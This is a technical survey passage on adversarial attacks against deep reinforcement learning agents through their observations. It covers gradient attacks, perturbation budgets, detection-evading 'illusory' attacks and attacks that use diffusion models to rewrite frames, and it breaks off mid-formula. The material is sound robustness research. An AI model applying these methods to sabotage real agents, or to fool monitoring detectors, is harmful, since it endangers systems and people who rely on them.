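# Attack objectives against deep reinforcement learning agents, and how the perturbation budget decides which is strongest

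## How a trained agent can be attacked through its observations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error, shifting towards behaviour that earns more numerical rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. A tiny, deliberate change to a neural network's input can change its output, even when a person sees no difference between the two inputs. Researchers first studied this weakness in image classifiers. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) then showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that slight changes to the screen images sharply reduced the scores of agents playing video games.

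The agent under attack, called the victim, is already trained, and its network stays fixed. The attacker changes only what the victim observes. The harm depends on the attacker's aim (any wrong move, the worst move, a wrong move at the right moment, or a whole losing sequence of moves) and on the attacker's budget, which limits how much, how often and where the attacker can change the observations. Aim and budget also depend on each other, since a plan for the whole game is of little use to an attacker who cannot change enough of the victim's moves to carry it out.

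### States, actions and returns

In Pong, a table-tennis game for the Atari 2600, two paddles knock a ball back and forth, and the agent controls one of them. The game's state at each time step is where the ball and paddles are and how they are moving. The agent receives an observation, the picture on the screen, rather than reading the state from the game's memory. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) shrank each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and fed the network the last four at once, because a single picture does not show which way the ball is going. The agent then picks an action, such as up or down, and receives a reward equal to the change in score, which is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent and −1 when it gets past the agent's own paddle.

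A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Most of the attack literature treats the observation as if it were the state and uses $s$ for both, which does no harm until an attacker pulls them apart. The return is the total reward from some time step onwards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

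$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, in an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Researchers often report the undiscounted sum of rewards over one episode, which is one complete game. In Pong, that sum ranges from −21, when the agent loses every point, to +21, when it wins every point.

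Three further quantities measure how good a position or a move is. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage is the difference between them, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which is negative for a move worse than the policy's average choice. When the ball is at the far side of the screen, up and down have almost the same action value, so every advantage is close to zero. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, their action values differ much more because only one of the two moves saves the point.

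The victim agents in the experiments were trained with a few standard methods. A DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the value of every available action and takes the action with the highest value. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced A3C, which uses several parallel copies of the agent to train a policy network (the actor) and a network that estimates values (the critic). A2C is the version in which the copies update in step. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is also an actor-critic method, and it limits how far the policy can move in one update. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) counts PPO among the most widely used algorithms in the field.

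Attacks are often tested in two families of environment, Atari games and MuJoCo. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) packaged the Atari games as a common platform, in which an agent sees screen images, chooses from at most 18 discrete actions and tries to reach a high score. Strong victim agents are easy to find for these games, since *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across 57 of them to 2020. MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which the agent moves a simulated body, typically a walking robot, by choosing continuous forces at the joints. The agent observes short lists of positions and velocities, and its rewards mostly measure forward progress.

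### A false observation amounts to a different policy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized the attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function $R$, a discount factor and transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, which depend only on the current state and action. Zhang and colleagues add a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the victim when the true state is $s$. Usually $B(s)$ contains every observation within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

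1. The environment is in the true state $s$.
2. The attacker replaces the observation by $h(s)$, a member of $B(s)$.
3. The victim draws an action from $\pi(a|h(s))$.
4. The environment moves to the next state, and pays out the reward, according to the true $s$ and the action.

In Pong, an observation attack changes the image the agent receives but not the ball's position, so the harm comes entirely from how the agent moves its paddle in response. This differs from data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with training, and from attacks by an opposing player, whose moves change the true state of the game.

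Now compare two agents. The first is the victim with policy $\pi$, looking at falsified observations. The second sees the truth but follows another policy, $\pi_h(a|s) = \pi(a|h(s))$. From the true state $s$, the first agent reaches $s'$ with probability

$$\sum_a \pi(a|h(s))\,p(s'|s,a) = \sum_a \pi_h(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a),$$

and the right-hand side is the corresponding probability for the second agent. The rewards match too, because they depend only on true states and actions. So the two agents produce the same games with the same probabilities, and they have the same expected return. The policy $\pi_h$ is the perturbed policy, and its value obeys the usual recursive equation for a policy in an ordinary decision process:

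$$V^{\pi_h}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|h(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi_h}(s')\right].$$

A three-state example from Zhang and colleagues shows how much harm swapping observations can do. The best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the second and third. The attacker shows the victim the second state when the true state is the first, and the first state when the true state is the second or third. The victim then takes the wrong action in every state, and its total reward is zero. A policy that picks at random in all three states does better because its choices don't depend on what it observes.

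Seen this way, the attacker's problem is a search over policies. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) defines the reachable policies as all the perturbed policies that an attacker within the budget can produce. The strongest attack produces the reachable policy with the lowest return. Increasing $\epsilon$ can add policies to this set but never remove them. If the victim takes the same action for every observation in $B(s)$, the attacker cannot change its action in that state. Searching over policies also shrinks the search space. A perturbation of the Atari input described above has $84 \times 84 \times 4 = 28{,}224$ numbers, whereas the policy in one state is a list of at most 18 probabilities. The hard part is working out which of these lists are reachable.

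This simple form of the equivalence assumes that the attacker's response depends only on the current state and does not change over time. It also covers random attackers if the perturbed policy is written as an average over the false observations, as Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) do in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An attacker with a fixed quota of perturbed steps may need to count them, and then the perturbed policy depends on the count as well as the state.

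### Computing the perturbation

The attacker usually finds the false picture using gradients, which are also used to train neural networks. Training calculates how the network's error changes with its weights and adjusts the weights. The attacker instead holds the weights fixed, calculates how some loss changes with each pixel of the input, and adjusts the pixels.

For a policy, a common loss is $J(x,a) = -\log \pi(a|x)$, where $x$ is the observation. It is large when the victim gives action $a$ a low probability. Let $a^*$ be the victim's preferred action on the clean observation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step that raises the loss for $a^*$:

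$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,a^*)\big).$$

Each pixel gets brighter or darker by exactly $\epsilon$, whichever makes the preferred action less likely. This is the untargeted form, since any other action may take over. In the targeted form the attacker names the replacement $a^\dagger$ and lowers its loss, so the sign of the step flips:

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,a^\dagger)\big).$$

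A slight change to every input can have a large effect because the small contributions add up. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate this with a linear unit that sums $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $\epsilon m n$. With 28,224 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the increase is about $28m$, while turning one typical pixel from black to white changes the sum by only about $m$. Deep networks are not linear, but over short distances they are often close enough to linear for the method to work.

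A DQN always takes the action with the highest value, so most infinitesimal changes to the input do not change its choice, and the gradient of that choice is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore computed the perturbation by first converting the action values into probabilities with a softmax function, which gives higher values more weight. The agent under attack still took the action with the highest value.

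One step relies on the network being roughly linear across the whole allowed distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k,a^*)\big)\Big).$$

The targeted form again has a minus sign and $a^\dagger$ in place of $a^*$. The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget after every step. If each pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$, projection clips any larger change to that limit. The attack requires tens or hundreds of passes through the network for each observation, while FGSM requires one forward and one backward pass.

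The choice between an untargeted and a targeted attack can matter more than one might expect. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested iterated versions of both on a standard image classifier with 78% accuracy on clean images. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and a budget of 2, the untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 31%, and an attack aimed at the class the network rated least likely reduced it to 23%. Raising the budget to 16 lowered accuracy only to 26% under the untargeted attack, but to 0.7% under the targeted one. These results concern single decisions by a 2016 classifier, and an agent's least likely action need not be its most damaging one, so they do not settle anything about agents. They do show that the gap between two attacks can change greatly with the budget even when their ranking stays the same.

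In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. If they are right, any further improvement would have to come mostly from the choice of loss. Later work on agents is consistent with this. A 2025 attack described in the survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, keeps the iterated gradient step but replaces the loss with a measure of how far the victim's whole distribution over actions has moved.

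### What the attacker knows

Computing the formulas above requires the victim's network. An attacker who knows the network's architecture and weights has white-box access, but may still lack other information. Sun and colleagues' attacker, for example, knows the victim's policy and can watch the game, but has no model of how the environment responds to actions.

A black-box attacker does not have the victim's weights. It can estimate the gradient by querying the victim with many slightly different inputs, which takes hundreds or thousands of queries per observation, according to Schott and colleagues. Alternatively, it can train a substitute agent on the same task, compute perturbations for the substitute, and show them to the real victim. Huang and colleagues tested the substitute method with one attacker who knew the victim's training algorithm and architecture but not its random starting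 weights, and another who did not know the algorithm either. The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less, but even the less informed attacker cut the score significantly in most of their games. White-box attacks test how badly a victim can fail, but their results only sometimes indicate what an outsider could do to it.

### Why the sequence matters

An attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the label is wrong. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) instead measures an attack on an agent by how much it reduces the agent's reward, so a wrong action matters only if it lowers that reward. In the paper's Pong illustration, a perturbation at step 84, when the ball is about to reach the paddle, sends the paddle down instead of up, and the agent loses the point. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball is still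 far away, does not reduce the reward.

The advantage function makes this exact. For a victim with policy $\pi$ and perturbed policy $\pi_h$, starting in state $s_0$,

$$V^{\pi_h}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_h}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

(On average, each advantage equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. In the sum, all the values cancel except the first.) The left side is the change in return, which the attacker wants to make as negative as possible. The right side adds up the advantages of the actions the victim takes under attack, in the states it reaches under attack. An attacker can therefore do damage by forcing actions with very negative advantages, or by leading the victim to states where such actions are available. An attack that optimizes one observation at a time, as FGSM and PGD do when the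 loss depends only on the current action, cannot plan a route to those states.

An untargeted attack can even steer the victim away from the worst outcome. Qiaoben and colleagues construct a grid world with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1, in which the best and worst routes pass through the same square and both leave it by moving right. An untargeted attacker lowers the probability of moving right on that square, because that is the victim's preferred move, and so makes the −1 exit harder to reach. The example proves that disrupting every action is not always the most damaging attack, but it does not show how often real tasks have this structure.

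There is also the matter of when to act. In an episode of $L$ steps the attacker can perturb or hold back at each one, which makes $2^L$ possible schedules before anyone has chosen a single perturbation. Nobody searches all of them, and the attacks in the literature differ largely in which simpler objective they put in place of the full problem:

- An untargeted attack pushes the victim away from its preferred action, usually at every step, and leaves the replacement to chance.
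- A worst-action attack pushes the victim towards the action with the lowest estimated value in the current state.
- A strategically timed attack perturbs only at selected steps, where a wrong action should cost the most.
- A steering attack leads the victim to a state, trajectory or policy of the attacker's choosing, which may or may not be the one with the lowest return.
- A return-minimising attack plans over the whole episode for the lowest total reward, and will let the victim play well for a while if that leads somewhere worse.

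## What a perturbation budget limits

A perturbation budget limits which false observations an attacker may show the victim. Some budgets cap the size of each change. Others cap the number of attacked steps, the total change over an episode, or how easily the victim could notice the attack. An attack can satisfy one of these limits and exceed another, so attackers in two papers that both report results for a budget of 0.1 may have had very different amounts of freedom.

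### The size of one change

Most papers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. Suppose the true observation is (0.50, 0.20, 0.90, 0.40) and the attacker shows the victim (0.53, 0.20, 0.86, 0.40). The changes are 0.03, 0, −0.04 and 0.

- The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, here 0.04. A budget of 0.04 in this norm lets the attacker move every input by up to 0.04 at once.
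- The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, here $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$. The attacker may spend an $L_2$ budget on one input or spread it thinly over many.
- The $L_0$ norm counts the inputs that changed, here 2, and ignores by how much. It suits an attacker who controls a couple of sensors or a small patch of the picture.

The same $\epsilon$ allows perturbations of very different sizes in different norms. Changing each of the 28,224 numbers in an Atari observation by $\epsilon$ gives a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of $\epsilon\sqrt{28{,}224} = 168\epsilon$. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001 allowed a rise of about $28m$ in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit, but an $L_2$ budget of 0.001 allows only about $0.17m$.

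An $L_2$ attacker can never do more than an $L_\infty$ attacker with the same $\epsilon$. If their budgets differ, each may be able to make changes that the other can't. For example, HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, observes 17 numbers. The $L_\infty$ budget of 0.15 that Sun and colleagues use there lets the attacker change all 17 by 0.15, an $L_2$ distance of 0.62. An attacker with an $L_2$ budget of 0.3 can't do that, but can change a single input by 0.3, which is over the $L_\infty$ limit.

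What a budget allows depends on its units as much as on its norm. The budget of 2 in Kurakin and colleagues' image experiment, on a scale from 0 to 255, is 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1. Budgets for robots are harder to compare, because the inputs mix heights, angles and velocities, and some training programs divide each input by its usual spread before passing it to the network. If a velocity typically varies by 2 and an angle by 0.1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 on the scaled inputs allows an error of 0.1 in the velocity and 0.005 in the angle. The same $\epsilon$ on the raw inputs allows an error of 0.05 in both.

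### Changes smaller than one grey level

An 8-bit pixel has 256 possible grey levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, or about 0.0039. Sun and colleagues tested PA-AD, an attack that learns which direction to push the victim's policy, on seven DQN and six A2C agents playing Atari games. They scaled pixels from 0 to 1 and set a budget in the $L_\infty$ norm for each victim. For 12 of the 13 victims, the budget was smaller than the gap between neighbouring grey levels. The smallest, 0.0002 for a DQN playing Pong, was about 0.05 of a level. The exception was the A2C agent playing Seaquest, with a budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 levels.

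Whether such a change can reach the network depends on where the attacker adds it. Sun and colleagues prepared the frames with wrappers, small preprocessing programs, from the Stable-Baselines library. The wrapper in its successor, Stable-Baselines3, stores the shrunken grey frames on a scale from 0 to 255 and keeps the data type of the game's output (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*). OpenRL's *atari wrappers* explicitly sets that type to 8-bit integers. In Digideep's *atari wrappers*, a separate step then converts the frames to floating-point numbers and divides them by 255.

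If the original experiments followed the same order, the perturbations must have been added after the frames became floating-point numbers. This is an inference from the code; Sun and colleagues do not report it. An attacker who could alter only the 8-bit frame could make no change within the budget in those 12 cases, because the smallest possible change to a pixel is one full level. Rounding a smaller perturbation doesn't help, because it erases any change below half a level and turns the 0.51 of a level allowed against the A2C agent in RoadRunner into a full level, which exceeds the budget.

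The experiments still show how sensitive these networks are. At $\epsilon = 0.0002$, random noise left the Pong score at 21, while PA-AD lowered it to −21. But the experiments do not show that someone tampering with a camera or a stored video could cause the same drop within that budget.

### A larger epsilon only adds policies

The reachable policies link the size of a perturbation to the harm it can do. With the budget as a subscript, they form the set

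$$\Pi_\epsilon(\pi) = \{\pi_h : h(s) \in B_\epsilon(s) \text{ for every } s\}.$$

Suppose $\epsilon_1 \le \epsilon_2$, in the same norm and the same units. Every observation within $\epsilon_1$ of $s$ is also within $\epsilon_2$, so every attacker who respects the smaller budget also respects the larger one. Hence

$$\Pi_{\epsilon_1}(\pi) \subseteq \Pi_{\epsilon_2}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\epsilon_2}(\pi)} V^{\pi'}(s_0) \le \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_{\epsilon_1}(\pi)} V^{\pi'}(s_0).$$

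The best possible attack therefore never gets weaker as $\epsilon$ grows, because the attacker can always leave the extra budget unspent.

Suppose a victim observes one number and moves left if it is below 0.5 and right otherwise. The game has two states, which the victim observes as 0.47 and 0.40 without an attack. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the attacker cannot change either move, so the victim's own policy is the only reachable one. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the attacker can flip the move in the first state, so two policies are reachable. With $\epsilon = 0.15$, it can flip either move or both, so four are reachable. The lowest return the attacker can cause can therefore drop only at $\epsilon = 0.03$ and $\epsilon = 0.10$. If the victim draws its actions at random, from probabilities that change continuously with the input, Sun and colleagues prove that the reachable policies form a connected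 set, and the harm can grow gradually with $\epsilon$.

A larger budget does not guarantee that a particular attack gets stronger. An attack with a fixed objective may use the extra budget to move the victim further in a direction that doesn't help the attacker, and an attack that learns may fail to find the best policy available. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, ran PA-AD against a HalfCheetah agent trained to be robust. The attack lowered the agent's discounted return of 331.4 by 6.6 at $\epsilon = 0.05$, but by only 3.0 at $\epsilon = 0.10$. The difference is well within the spread of the results, so it may be chance. But a perfect search could not have done worse with the larger budget, because every attack available at 0.05 is also available at 0.10.

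### Counting steps and adding up changes

A step budget $\Gamma$ limits how many observations the attacker may falsify in one episode, and it leaves open which ones, a problem that strategically timed attacks try to solve. A total budget $C$ limits the sum of all the changes:

$$\sum_t \lVert h(s_t) - s_t \rVert \le C.$$

In an episode of 1,000 steps, a total budget of 10 allows a change of 0.01 at every step, 0.1 at a hundred steps, or 1 at ten steps. An attacker with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\Gamma = 100$ is also limited to a total of 10, but can't make changes of 1 or perturb all 1,000 steps. The nesting argument still applies, because raising $\Gamma$ or $C$ adds attacks and removes none.

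### One epsilon for every input and every state

A single $L_\infty$ budget allows the same maximum error in every input. Chen and colleagues show how much the effect of an error can vary between inputs, using Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that observes 11 numbers. They added a constant error to one input at a time and averaged the total reward of a PPO agent over 20 episodes. Without any error, the average was 3547.9. The table gives the results for four inputs.

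| Constant error | Height | Torso angle | Vertical velocity | Torso angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3282.5 | 3580.5 | 3435.4 | 3475.6 |
| 0.2 | 2169.2 | 3575.7 | 3035.1 | 3395.5 |
| 0.3 | 1501.0 | 3468.9 | 1967.7 | 1627.0 |
| 0.4 | 1093.8 | 3583.8 | 994.7 | 414.6 |

An error of 0.4 in the torso's angular velocity cuts the agent's reward to 414.6, while the same error in the torso's angle leaves it at 3583.8, slightly more than with no error. The ranking of inputs by sensitivity also changes with the size of the error. Height is the most sensitive of the 11 inputs up to an error of 0.3, but only the third most sensitive at 0.4. These errors are constant rather than optimised by an attacker, so the figures measure sensitivity, not the worst case.

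Chen and colleagues propose to begin with the loss of return that someone is willing to tolerate, $\beta$, and to look for the largest budgets that respect it. Each input $i$ in each state $s$ gets its own budget $r_i(s)$:

$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\Big[\sum_i r_i(s)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{h \in \mathcal{V}_r}\big[J(\pi) - J(\pi_h)\big] \le \beta.$$

Here $J$ is the expected discounted return, $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states the victim visits without an attack, and $\mathcal{V}_r$ is the set of all attackers within the budgets. The constraint concerns the worst of these attackers, so checking it exactly would require solving the attacker's whole problem again for every candidate $r$.

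They therefore approximate. They evaluate the victim's perturbed actions in the states it visits without an attack, and add a penalty for large changes in its action probabilities, because such changes would lead it to other states. They then replace the loss with a quadratic function of the perturbation. As long as no budget hits its upper or lower limit, the solution is

$$r_i(s) = \frac{\kappa - |g_i(s)|}{M_{ii}(s)}.$$

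The slope $g_i(s)$ measures how fast the average advantage of the victim's actions changes as input $i$ moves, and $M_{ii}(s)$ is an upper estimate of the curvature. The number $\kappa$ is the same for all states and grows with $\beta$. Inputs with steeper slopes or more curvature get smaller budgets.

With $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.20 on HalfCheetah, the largest loss that any of four attacks caused ranged from 11.6 to 399.2 across four differently trained agents. The tolerance $\beta$ predicted the damage better, though not reliably. Across 48 combinations of task, agent and tolerance, the largest loss stayed within $\beta$ in 77% of cases and within $1.25\beta$ in 85%. Some losses far exceeded $\beta$, such as the 127.7 that one Hopper agent lost when the tolerance was 40.

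Discounting can also make the damage look smaller than it is. Against the ordinary PPO agent on Hopper, with $\beta = 40$, PA-AD reduced the discounted return by 21.0, or about 8%, but the undiscounted reward per episode fell from 3471.7 to 2489.8, or 28%. A budget of this kind is better for measuring how much error an agent can tolerate than for ranking attacks, because it is designed to limit the damage.

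Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the budget to the state for a different purpose, which is to train agents under attack. Their example is a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground it can recover from badly wrong observations. On the bridge the same errors may make crossing impossible, and an agent that never gets across has nothing to learn from. They allow an attack $\xi$ only if

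$$Q_\xi(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

The three values are the best returns an agent could achieve if it had adapted to $\xi$, to the worst attack in the full budget, and to the absence of any attack. With a clean value of 100, a worst value of 20 and $\alpha = 0.6$, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of at least 68 under $\xi$. In practice the best adapted policies are unknown, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. A gradient attack determines the direction of the perturbation, and its size is the largest that a learned value function predicts will respect the limit.

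They tested this on HalfCheetah, defining the worst attack with an $L_2$ limit of 0.3. Agents trained against perturbations of one constant size held up against that size but were less protected against much smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, and training with reward-preserving attacks at $\alpha = 0.6$ did better still. The comparison covers one task with three training runs per setting, but it suggests that a robustness score at one $\epsilon$ may be a poor guide to how the same agent does at another.

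### What the victim could notice

The budgets so far measure the distance between the false observation and the true one. The victim cannot check that distance, because it never sees the true observation. It can check whether its observations look normal. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, made this the budget. Let $\rho$ be the probability of each sequence of observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_h$ the probability of the same sequence under attacker $h$. The attacker solves

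$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}_h[G_0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_h) \le k.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\rho/\rho_h)$ over sequences drawn from $\rho$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. With $k = 0$, no test of what the victim sees and does can detect the attack better than guessing. Any divergence above zero adds up over independent episodes, so a victim that collects enough of them can detect the attack.

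Their smallest example lasts one step. The game starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and a victim that sees the true state earns 1 on average. An attacker with no limit on detection always shows the wrong state, which cuts the victim's return to 0, but the victim then sees state 1 two thirds of the time instead of the usual third. An undetectable attacker always shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and shows state 1 half the time when the true state is 2. The victim still sees the two states in the usual proportions, and it earns 1/6. (These returns fit a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 1/2 for the right action in state 2, and 0 for a wrong action.) The victim therefore earns 1/6 more when the attacker has to stay undetected, and the calculation doesn't use the distance between the two observations.

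Franzmeyer and colleagues then compared attacks on four simulated control tasks, including HalfCheetah, under the same $L_2$ limit. Conventional attacks reduced the victim's return more, but a detector tuned to give false alarms 3% of the time caught almost all of them. It rarely caught the illusory attacks, which scored higher than conventional attacks once the researchers stopped counting damage from episodes in which the detector raised an alarm. This scoring assumes that the victim can do something useful after an alarm, which Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in practice. In a separate study, ten people watched videos of two of the tasks. They recognised conventional attacks with high accuracy but judged illusory attacks suspicious about as often as clean videos, though ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

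### Changing the content of the picture

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that illusory attacks do not scale to images. They also object to norm budgets for images, arguing that noise within such a budget rarely changes what a picture shows. In their driving simulator, an attack with $\epsilon = 15/255$ covers the picture with visible noise but leaves the pedestrians on the crossing in place. Their own attack, SHIFT, can remove the pedestrians.

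SHIFT replaces the norm ball around the true picture with other conditions on the false one. The false picture should be close to a picture that the game could produce and that differs from the true one. It should also be a possible next frame after those the victim has seen. Another measure, faithfulness, adds up how far the recent observations have strayed from the truth. These are hard to compute exactly, so SHIFT approximates them with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, the attack nudges the picture towards one that makes the victim choose an action of low value in the true state. A second network, trained on real frames, pulls the result back towards realistic pictures.

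One version of the attack, SHIFT-O, generates each picture from the true history of the game, and the other, SHIFT-I, from the false history the victim has seen. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested both in Freeway, a road-crossing game, on an agent that cleans up its observations with its own diffusion model. Raising PA-AD's $\epsilon$ from 1/255 to 15/255 lowered this agent's score only from 30.8 to 29.0. The agent scored 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. Its defence must explain much of PA-AD's weakness here, because an undefended DQN in the earlier PA-AD experiments fell from 34 to 9 in the same game with an $\epsilon$ of only 0.0003.

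The SHIFT-O pictures scored 0.999 against the true frames on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means identical, and the PA-AD pictures at 15/255 scored 0.589. This is likely because SHIFT-O redraws a few small objects completely and leaves the rest almost unchanged. An $L_\infty$ limit prevents such large changes to individual pixels, but they barely lower a score averaged over the whole picture.

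SHIFT also shows that what a step budget limits depends on which steps count as attacked. When the attacker could strike at only a quarter of the steps, the defended agent's Freeway score rose from 21.8 to 28.0 under SHIFT-O but fell from 10.6 to 7.4 under SHIFT-I. SHIFT-O shows the agent the true frame on the steps it doesn't attack. SHIFT-I keeps generating false frames on those steps so that its imaginary game stays consistent, though it no longer chooses them to mislead. Those steps don't count against its budget, even though the agent still isn't seeing the real game.

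Both versions could be detected. SHIFT-O can make an object vanish between two frames, which a victim that remembers the earlier frame might notice. SHIFT-I's frames follow plausibly from one another but drift away from the real game, so a single true frame could expose the attack. Sun, Liu and colleagues leave open the problem of finding an attack that is better than existing ones at changing the content, fitting the history and staying close to the real game.

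## Attacks that force a bad action at each step

The perturbation budget limits which false observations an attacker may show the victim. The simplest attacks choose among these using only the current state. At every time step, they search for the allowed observation that best optimizes some loss and show it to the victim. The untargeted attacks MinBest and MaxDiff need only the victim's policy, while the worst-action attacks MinQ and Robust Sarsa also need an estimate of each action's value.

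### MinBest

MinBest is the attack that Huang and colleagues ran on Atari agents. It looks for the observation that makes the victim's preferred action least likely:

$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} -\log \pi(a^*|x').$$

Huang and colleagues took a single FGSM step per frame. The attack relies on the assumption that the preferred action, $a^*$, is good, which is reasonable for a well-trained victim.

They trained agents for Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders with DQN, A3C and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO). For each game and algorithm they trained five agents from different random weights, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the score over ten episodes. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, the attack cut the score by half or more in many cases. The DQN agents were the most vulnerable, especially in Pong, Seaquest and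 Space Invaders.

Huang and colleagues also compared norms. To keep the comparison fair, they gave each attacker a budget equal to the norm of a change of $\epsilon$ to all $d$ inputs. In the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, this budget is $\epsilon d$. With 28,224 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.001$, it is enough to turn about 28 inputs from black to white. The $L_1$ attack did the most damage for the same $\epsilon$. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

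A linear approximation suggests why. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss, the $L_\infty$ attack raises the loss by $\epsilon d$ times the mean of $|g_i|$. The $L_2$ attack raises it by $\epsilon d$ times the root mean square, and the $L_1$ attack by up to $\epsilon d$ times the maximum. The mean is never larger than the root mean square, which is never larger than the maximum. (In practice the $L_1$ attack has to spread its budget over several pixels, because no pixel can go beyond black or white.)

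Zhang and colleagues ran a stronger version in 2020, with ten PGD steps and a budget of one grey level. It lowered a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21 in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway, and from 1308 to 56 in BankHeist. The Pong and Freeway scores are the lowest possible.

### MaxDiff

Zhang and colleagues introduced MaxDiff under the name maximal action difference (MAD). It compares the victim's whole distribution over actions with and without the perturbation:

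$$\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x')\big) = \max_{x' \in B(x)} \sum_a \pi(a|x)\log\frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi(a|x')}.$$

If the victim puts all its probability on one action when it sees the true observation, this is the same as MinBest. Otherwise the two can differ. Suppose a victim has three actions, worth 10, 9.8 and 0, and the attacker can choose between two false observations, A and B.

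| Observation | Probabilities of the three actions | MinBest loss | MaxDiff divergence | Expected action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.69 | 0 | 9.41 |
| A | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.84 | 9.32 |
| B | 0.25, 0.10, 0.65 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 3.48 |

MinBest chooses A, which swaps the best action for one almost as good. MaxDiff chooses B, which does far more harm, but only by luck, because MaxDiff's loss doesn't contain the action values. If the third action were worth 9.9 instead of 0, B would raise the victim's expected value from 9.905 to 9.915.

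MaxDiff also works for continuous actions, where no single action has a probability to lower. A PPO agent that controls a simulated robot draws its joint forces from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(x)$ and a covariance $\Sigma$ that does not depend on the state. The divergence then becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu(x)-\mu(x')\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(x)-\mu(x')\big),$$

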